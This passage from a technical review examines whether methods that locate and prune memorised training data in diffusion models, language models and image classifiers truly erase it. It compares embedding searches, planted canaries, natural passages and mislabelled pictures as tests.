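Recovering a picture does not by itself show that the model had kept it. The search uses the training picture as its target, so it might put the picture into the embedding rather than find it in the network. The embedding is large enough for this, with 59,136 adjustable numbers compared with 16,384 in the model's internal version of a picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues used 1,000 search steps to make the unpruned model reproduce all 100 photographs they tried from a collection it had not memorised.

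The test therefore depends on how quickly the search succeeds. The table shows the percentage of pictures the model copied after different numbers of steps. These figures come from a more detailed set of results and differ from the main ones by one or two percentage points.

| Search steps | After NeMo | After Wanda | Pictures never memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
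| 1 | 73 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 79 | 18 | 0 |
| 25 | 94 | 49 | 0 |
| 50 | 99 | 73 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 86 | 8 |
| 150 | 99 | 91 | 25 |

Kowalczuk and colleagues limited the search to 50 steps, which recovered most of the memorised pictures but at most 2 per cent of the others. Reliably reproducing an arbitrary photograph took about 500 steps. Even pictures that the model had drawn from ordinary prompts took about 200, so the model's ability to draw something similar does not by itself explain the fast recovery of memorised pictures. Starting the search from random numbers instead of the original prompt made little difference at 50 steps.

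The evidence against NeMo is stronger than the evidence against Wanda. In 50 steps, the search raised the typical similarity for pictures the model had never memorised from 0.17 to 0.48, so the search itself produces some of the similarity. Recovered pictures typically scored 0.91 after NeMo, far above the cut-off, but 0.76 after Wanda, only just above it. A slightly stricter cut-off could therefore have lowered Wanda's recovery rate a lot. Choosing Wanda's weights separately for each picture also reduced recovery to 46 per cent, which suggests that the weights it chooses have some connection to the particular picture.

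Another possible objection is that the memorised pictures, many of them product photographs and podcast covers, are simply easier to reproduce. Kowalczuk and colleagues partly answer this. They fine-tuned all the model's weights so that embeddings which had triggered a memorised picture produced varied substitutes instead. The same 50-step search then recovered only 2 per cent of the pictures, so they are not easy for every similar model to reproduce. But this model had been trained specifically against such searches, and a model that had never seen the pictures would be a better comparison. The fine-tuning may also have left some content in place, because a 100-step search from random numbers recovered 29 per cent of the pictures. A 100-step search for never-memorised pictures, starting from their own prompts, recovered 8 per cent.

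Similarly, *JaRS* (2026) points out that a method that locates the copied part of a picture, rather than weights, must return an empty region when the picture contains nothing memorised.

### Copies of part of a picture

A whole-picture score can miss a copied object on a new background. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the foreground and background separately with the training pictures. They used the original 500 prompts and did not search for other embeddings. Most of the methods they tested, including NeMo and Wanda, eliminated over 90 per cent of the whole-picture copies, but foreground copies persisted.

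They also found that one prompt could produce several memorised pictures. With 20 attempts per prompt, the number of different matches reached 17. A test that compares each output only with the picture originally paired with the prompt would miss the others.

Kowalczuk and colleagues applied the foreground test to the 388 prompts that repeat only part of a picture. After NeMo, they found no copied foregrounds with the original prompts, whereas Di and colleagues had found that foreground copying persisted. The measures differed, as Di and colleagues used a more pixel-based similarity score and compared every output with all the memorised pictures they could obtain. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used other embeddings, the rate of foreground copies rose to 35 per cent after NeMo and 24 per cent after Wanda. The same search on pictures that the model had not memorised gave 7 per cent, so the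 control separates memorised from unmemorised pictures less clearly here than it does for whole pictures.

### What a failed recovery means

Heavier pruning did stop the search from recovering most of the pictures. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used Wanda to remove 5 per cent of the feed-forward weights it examines, instead of 1 per cent, the search recovered 8 per cent of the pictures. When they removed 10 per cent, it recovered 1 per cent. But the model's other pictures also got worse. Removing 10 per cent of those weights raised the model's FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 14.4 to 37.3 (lower is better). The pruned model also followed reworded versions of the memorised prompts less closely.

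A search can fail to reproduce a memorised picture because pruning erased the picture or because it damaged the model's general ability to draw. A model that can no longer draw faces, for example, cannot reproduce a memorised portrait even if the portrait's details survive elsewhere in the weights. As a positive control, the experimenter could have the pruned model draw some new pictures from ordinary prompts, then check whether the search can reproduce them as quickly as it did in the unpruned model. If it can't, its failure on memorised pictures is weak evidence that they were erased.

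The search itself may also be too weak. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares several tests on models from which researchers had tried to remove concepts, such as a kind of object or an artist's style. It distinguishes a model that has lost a concept from one that only avoids generating it. After one removal method, RECE, a classifier recognised the concept in 4 per cent of the pictures generated from ordinary prompts. One input search raised this to 7 per cent and another to 58 per cent. Someone who had run only the weaker search might have concluded that the concept was gone.

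With another method, STEREO, the concept appeared at most 6 per cent of the time under either search. But when Lu and colleagues ran the first 10 of 50 steps on the original model and the rest on the edited model, it appeared 21 per cent of the time. The partial picture already contains some information about the concept, so this result needs its own negative control, in which a model that never learned the concept finishes the same picture.

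### Agreement between located sets

Nobody knows which weights store a memorised picture, so researchers can't measure recall for NeMo or Wanda on these pictures. They can still check whether a method's results are consistent. If a method finds where the network stores a picture, it should select much the same weights for every input that produces that picture, and the selected weights should differ more from one picture to another.

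Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this with one memorised picture. They ran the search from 100 random starting points and found 100 embeddings that all reproduced it. These embeddings lay further apart than the starting points. They ran NeMo and Wanda on each embedding and recorded the weights selected, then averaged the IoU between these selections over all pairs of embeddings in each layer. For comparison, they did the same with 100 prompts for different memorised pictures.

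The overlap (IoU) for one picture was no higher than the overlap between different pictures. With Wanda, it stayed below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the higher figures are misleading because Kowalczuk and colleagues counted the overlap as 1 whenever neither input led to any selection in a layer, and NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers. If two inputs led to an overlap of 0.6 in one layer and no selections in three others, the average over the four would be 0.9, even though the overlap was only moderate in the one layer with any selections.

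This also changes how to interpret the high overlap that Chavhan and colleagues reported, which they took as evidence that many memorised pictures share a location. If a method selects similar weights for different pictures, and no more similar weights for the same picture, its selection does not depend on which picture the model draws. The selected weights may still help to control copying in general.

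Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and conclude that memorisation in these models is not local at all. Their results on NeMo don't establish this, because the neurons NeMo examines are the entries of $yW_V$, where $y$ is the text embedding and $W_V$ is a fixed table of weights. This calculation doesn't use the picture, so very different embeddings will generally produce different values even when they lead to the same picture. Suppose some later weights produce a podcast cover whenever they receive a strong enough signal, and three embeddings send that signal through neurons A, B and C respectively. NeMo would identify a different neuron each time, although the same weights produce the cover.

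Wanda chooses weights in layers that do process the picture, so its low agreement is more informative. But it too chooses them by how active their neurons are, and an active neuron may not store anything. Kowalczuk and colleagues also compared neuron values in other parts of the network. In layers that work directly on the picture's features, the values differed much more between pictures than between embeddings for the same picture, and this gap was larger in deeper layers. They consider this natural because different pictures require different values. The result also leaves open the possibility that the various embeddings for a picture converge on a shared store that neither method found.

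Their fine-tuning erased the pictures, but this does not show whether each one was spread across the denoising network or confined to a few weights. The fine-tuning changed every weight in that network, so it could have worked in either case.

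## Whether planted examples stand in for ordinary memorised data

Researchers plant examples, such as random strings, so that they can be sure what the model memorised. But the data people want to remove, such as letters, book pages and medical notes, share their vocabulary and grammar with millions of other texts. A localisation method may find a random string because the string is so unlike the rest of the training data, but fail on a page of a novel. Success may not even carry over from one kind of natural text to another. BalancedSubnet, for example, suppressed web passages but left 60 per cent of famous quotations intact.

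### Random strings and children's stories

*Memorization Sinks* provides the most direct comparison. The researchers trained an ordinary model on the same mix of children's stories as in their masking experiment, with 100 stories repeated 128 times among 20,000 that appeared once. They trained another model on data in which each repeated story had a canary attached, here a string of random tokens.

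They then applied Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients, using Chang and colleagues' code, and switched off a growing share of the top-ranked feed-forward neurons in each layer. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the repeated texts, and damage by the rise in loss on new stories.

Integrated Gradients removed the canaries well but the natural stories poorly. Hard Concrete removed neither well and generally did more damage than Integrated Gradients. Both methods did more damage when the target was a natural story, and the gap was wider for Integrated Gradients. Testing Integrated Gradients only on canaries would therefore have overstated how well it removes natural stories.

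The difference in forgetting may look larger than it is, because the loss on a canary can rise further. A model guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8, on a random string. Its loss might be only 2 on a simple story it has never seen. If an ablation undid half of the memorisation, the loss would rise by about 5.4 on the canary and by 1 on the story. Dividing each rise by the largest possible rise would put them on the same scale. This difference in scale does not explain the extra damage to new stories, at least when the number of ablated neurons is the same.

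The researchers planted both the natural stories and the canaries, so the experiment shows that the kind of text matters, not that planting itself is misleading. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by planting natural text, as Wei and colleagues did in the Hubble models. Children's stories with a small vocabulary resemble one another more than web pages do, so a memorised story may overlap unusually heavily with the rest of what the model learned.

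The two kinds of planted example also differ in when the model memorises them. Image classifiers usually learn the general pattern first and the wrong labels later. In the model with repeated stories, the loss on those stories and on new ones fell together. Eichin and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia. After 10,000 training steps, the model already predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in passages it would end up reciting, and its score on a grammar test first levelled off at about the same time. A method that looks for weights that change late in training might therefore work on wrong labels but miss memorised text.

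### Why training may favour shared weights

*Memorization Sinks* also gives a theorem about why natural text should be hard to separate. Like the theorem on co-adaptation, it concerns a simplified two-layer network described by a single table of weights $W$. Each input has shared features, which carry meaning and are enough to predict all the ordinary examples, and identifying features, which work like a serial number. The identifying features of the memorised example, $n$, have nothing in common with those of any other example.

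Let $W^*$ be the smallest table that fits the ordinary examples, where the squared size $\lVert W \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Let $\Delta$ be the change in output that the network needs in order to memorise the extra example. With $n$ scaled to length 1, the cleanly separated solution is

$$W_{\text{sep}} = W^* + \Delta n^{\top}, \qquad \lVert W_{\text{sep}} \rVert^2 = \lVert W^* \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

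An engineer could subtract $\Delta n^{\top}$ and erase the example without changing any other prediction. Training does not reach this solution, according to the theorem.

The proof relies on an earlier result that training such a network in very small steps, from a suitable starting point, leads to the smallest table that fits all the examples. Spreading the change over directions the network already uses gives a smaller table than the separated solution does. Suppose $W^*$ uses three directions and $\Delta$ has length 2. The separated solution adds 4 to the squared size, while the shared solution adds less than 1.5. The shared solution strengthens each of the three directions by at most 0.5 and adds a fourth of strength at most 0.5. The squares of these increases add up to at most 1, and their overlap with the existing weights adds less than 0.5.

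These figures depend on several assumptions. $W^*$ must use $k > 2$ directions, each with strength below $1/2k$. $\Delta$ must be longer than 1 and at right angles to every output $W^*$ can produce. The proof also assumes that some shared solution fits every example. The difference between a natural passage and a canary seems to enter only through this last assumption. Presumably the shared features can be used to fit a natural passage but not a random string, though the proof does not derive this.

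The theorem also rules out only perfect separation. A network could put 99 per cent of the change into the identifying features and 1 per cent into the shared ones without contradicting the theorem, and an engineer could probably remove the example from that network with little harm. The argument makes it plausible that natural text shares weights with general ability, but only experiments can show how much.

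### How a model recites injected text

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied planted passages in Pythia. They made two copies of a partly trained model and continued training both on the original data, but inserted new passages into the data for one of them. Each passage was 256 tokens long and came from a web page published after Pythia's training data ended. They also made a shuffled version of each passage, with its tokens in random order.

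After the same number of exposures, the models usually recited longer stretches of the natural passages than of the shuffled ones. The only exception among six checkpoints was an early one of the 2.8-billion-weight model. If a model mainly used rare token sequences to look up stored text, the shuffled passages should have been easier to memorise. Later checkpoints, which were better at predicting language in general, memorised more of both kinds.

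Huang and colleagues tested what a model's recitation of a memorised passage depended on. They gave the model the opening of the passage, replaced the model's internal values at one token and one layer with values from unrelated text, and checked whether the next memorised token changed. Some tokens depended on the opening, while others stayed the same wherever the researchers made the replacement. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the bracket that opened it. No single set of internal values from the opening accounted for the whole continuation.

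A model can predict some tokens in a memorised passage from its general language ability. A copy of the model that was not trained on the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of 2,000 memorised tokens. If a localisation method is scored on all the tokens, some of the neurons it finds will belong to ordinary language processing. An experimenter who has such a copy could score the method only on the tokens that the copy gets wrong.

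For those harder tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal values from the model that had memorised the passages into the one that had not. Copying from a single layer could make the second model produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. They then tested whether the second model's own weights could do a layer's share of the work. For a feed-forward block, they calculated

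$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ is the success rate when the second model receives the block's output from the first, $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate when it receives only the block's input and computes the output with its own weights, and $p_{\text{none}}$ is the rate when it receives neither. If the three rates are 60, 40 and 10 per cent, $R$ is 0.6, so the block's ordinary weights account for 60 per cent of its effect.

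In most layers $R$ was above 0.5, for both feed-forward blocks and attention. It fell to about 0.3 in four places, all in the lower layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation does not come from specific weights, but acknowledge that these four places probably store memorised information. Their results support a mixture of stored details and general ability better than the claim that memorisation has no location at all. This part of the study used only the smallest model, which has 160 million weights.

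One failed prompt is weak evidence that a natural passage is gone, because different parts of the passage can depend on different cues. Huang and colleagues tested three removal methods on paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised in ordinary training. They prompted the model with about 1,000 altered openings per paragraph, either moving the point where the prompt stopped or replacing a word with a similar one. The table shows the longest correct continuation for each paragraph, out of 50 tokens, averaged over the paragraphs.

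| Removal method | Original opening | Moved opening | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Training a few selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The figures for altered openings are the best of many attempts, which raises them somewhat. But for the two training methods, the share of paragraphs that the model could recite in full rose from 22 to 56 per cent, which is too much to be luck. Switching off neurons withstood altered openings better, although the model often repeated itself. Merullo and colleagues later found that their curvature edit and BalancedSubnet were far less sensitive to moved openings.

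### Passages a model guesses and passages it recalls

If general ability supplies part of a passage, a model may need very little memory to reproduce some extractable passages. *Guess or Recall?* divides the passages that Pythia can recite into guessed and recalled. A passage counts as guessed if its opening determines more than about half of the tokens in the continuation, for instance because the continuation repeats a line or follows a template. All the others count as recalled.

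The researchers tested whether this division matches anything inside the model by recording its attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They trained small image-recognition networks to use these records to classify passages as guessed, recalled or non-memorised. The worst-sorted group scored 89.0 out of 100. An earlier scheme with four groups, based partly on how often a passage occurred in training, scored 64.7. Sorting into four groups is harder than sorting into three, but correcting for this did not close the gap between the best three-group and four-group schemes.

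The number of copies added little to the sorting. The researchers infer that a random canary and a software licence repeated 1,000 times look much the same in the attention weights. That would support using canaries as controls, but the researchers drew their passages from ordinary training data and did not plant canaries to check. Their inference is consistent with the experiment on children's stories, because that experiment ablated feed-forward neurons, which are not part of the attention weights.

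The distinction between guessing and recall may also explain some earlier results. Attention in the lower layers best identified guessed passages, and attention between neighbouring tokens in the last layers best identified recalled ones. The researchers found that 54 per cent of the paragraphs Stoehr and colleagues used in 2024 were computer code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to guess. The low-layer attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found may therefore have more to do with guessing than with recall. A set of natural passages can also mislead if many of them are easy to complete.

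Eichin and colleagues provide evidence against this split between layers. They excluded code and passages with repeated sequences, which should have removed many of the guessable passages. The remaining memorised passages were still most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and the weights whose removal stopped recitation were also mostly in those layers. *Guess or Recall?* classifies attention patterns without ablating anything, so Eichin and colleagues' ablations are better evidence of which layers recitation needs.

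### Repetition and the cost of removal

Eichin and colleagues also measured how training on other text affected the model's prediction of passages with more than five copies in the training data and of passages with five or fewer. Training on other text kept worsening the prediction of the heavily repeated passages, and each new copy improved it again. Other text had little effect on the prediction of the rare passages. A story planted 128 times may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for a licence that appears all over the web, but a poor one for a letter that appears twice in the training data.

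It is not clear how many passages of the second kind exist. In 2024, Huang and colleagues examined by hand the passages that the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model had apparently memorised from very few copies. Just over half followed templates, and the rest were variants of more common texts, sequences with an obvious continuation, or combinations of frequent phrases. When the researchers inserted a passage into the training data once, the model could recite only about 12 tokens of it, even with much smaller training batches than Pythia's original ones. Some of the rare passages that Eichin and colleagues studied may also have had near-copies in the data, and each of that study's groups had only 32 passages.

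Eichin and colleagues nevertheless found evidence that natural text can sometimes be removed with little damage to the rest of the model. Using scores recorded later in training, they stopped the 1-billion-weight model from reciting the passages by zeroing about 0.002 per cent of its weights. The smaller ablations raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1. *Memorization Sinks* reports much worse results for natural stories, but its methods could switch off only whole feed-forward neurons, while Eichin and colleagues could remove single weights, including attention weights. Some of the apparent entanglement may therefore come from removing whole neurons at a time.

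That explanation needs to be tested by removing natural passages and canaries from the same model with the same methods. Eichin and colleagues did not include canaries, and they say it remains unclear how their ablations affect robustness and other predictions. They also leave open whether their findings apply to networks trained with wrong labels.

### How planting changes the network

Planting examples can change the model as well as the data. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, and it classified 68.7 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with 77.2 per cent for the same design trained on correct labels. A localisation method that works on the first network has therefore been tested on a less accurate network than an engineer would want to use.

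Memorising the wrong labels may not explain the whole 8.5-point gap. A tenth of the pictures no longer had a useful label, so the network also had less correct data to learn from. A third network, trained without those pictures, would separate the two effects. The damage may also extend beyond the memorised labels, since accuracy stayed well below 77.2 per cent even after the curvature edit removed nearly all of them. However, the edit itself may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

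Wrong labels also leave a network with two competing answers, the wrong label and the true class. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several kinds of image classifier with 20 to 80 per cent of the labels redrawn at random. They tested whether the hidden layers still contained information about the true classes.

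One test finds, for each class, the main direction of a layer's values for the training pictures with that label, then assigns a new picture to the class with the closest direction. The test uses the same corrupted labels the network trained on, but it can still work because the errors are spread across the classes. With ten classes and 80 per cent of the labels redrawn, 28 per cent of the pictures labelled "frog" are frogs, while each of the other classes makes up only 8 per cent.

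As the networks memorised the wrong labels, their accuracy on new pictures fell. The accuracy of the test usually fell less in the best layers. In many of the networks, Ketha and Ramaswamy could improve accuracy without more training by replacing the final layer's weights with the directions they had found, so the information was in a form that the network itself could use.

ResNet-18, the most modern design tested, was a partial exception. Replacing its final weights often made it worse, especially when fewer labels were wrong. A second, non-linear test used ResNet-18's early layers and recovered the true classes better than the network's own output did. But that test already worked well on those layers before training, so much of its success may come from the pictures themselves.

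A network easily loses a wrong label when the neurons storing it are ablated, provided it can fall back on the right answer. It may still produce many words of a memorised passage after ablation, even if the method found the right neurons, because its general ability often favours the same words. A method could therefore locate the label and the passage equally accurately and still look much worse on the passage.

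### Atypical pictures and human mistakes

Some evidence supports using mislabelled pictures as a stand-in for naturally memorised ones. In 2023, Maini and colleagues repeated their layer tests on atypical pictures with no planted errors. They chose about 5,000 pictures from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10 that networks trained without them would label correctly less than half the time. Although there were few of them, these pictures together contributed about as much to the gradients as all the typical ones, as mislabelled pictures had. Rewinding single layers again suggested that memorisation was spread through the network.

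In retraining tests by Maini and colleagues, memorisation of atypical pictures looked even harder to localise than memorisation of mislabelled ones. Whichever layer they retrained on typical pictures alone, the network again labelled all the atypical pictures correctly. With mislabelled pictures, the network had recovered the memorised labels for most retrained layers, but not all.

This comparison is less clear-cut than the one with wrong labels, because a retrained layer can sometimes classify an atypical picture correctly from general rules. But general rules alone should succeed less than half the time on these pictures, so many of the other correct answers must have depended on the frozen layers. The similarity between the two kinds of picture has also been shown only for layers, because the search that found about five neurons per memorised label compared mislabelled pictures with clean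 ones in general and did not test atypical pictures separately.

Random wrong labels also resemble human labelling errors on at least one measure. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, calculated each training picture's gradient for the final layer of the network and measured how many directions the gradients spread over. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation that lies in direction $k$, the effective rank is

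$$\text{er} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

The effective rank is 4 when variation is divided equally among four directions, and 1 when it is all in a single direction. The rank rises while a network memorises wrong labels and falls afterwards. In ResNet-18, it peaked at about 29 when all labels were correct and at 97 when 60 per cent were wrong, so planting errors changes the course of training as well as the finished network.

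Bathula and Joshi then removed one picture at a time from the calculation to see how much each added to the rank. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, mislabelled pictures made up 95.0 per cent of the 100 largest contributors. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10N, whose labels come from human annotators. About 40 per cent of these labels were wrong, and the mislabelled pictures made up 94.4 per cent of the top 100.

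The agreement is weaker over the full ranking. The AUC was 0.68 for random errors and 0.61 for human ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The measure also uses gradients from only the final layer, so it can flag a picture as probably mislabelled but cannot show where the network stores the label. Similar detection scores therefore do not show whether a localisation method would work equally well on both kinds of error.

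Each memorised wrong label added 0.075 to the effective rank on average, while the most difficult correctly labelled pictures, those with the highest loss, slightly reduced it. Bathula and Joshi take this as evidence that the measure responds to wrong labels rather than to difficulty. But a high loss means the network had not yet learned to label those pictures confidently, so the comparison is between memorised examples and examples it had probably not memorised. A fairer test would use atypical pictures that the network already labels correctly, such as those Maini and colleagues selected.
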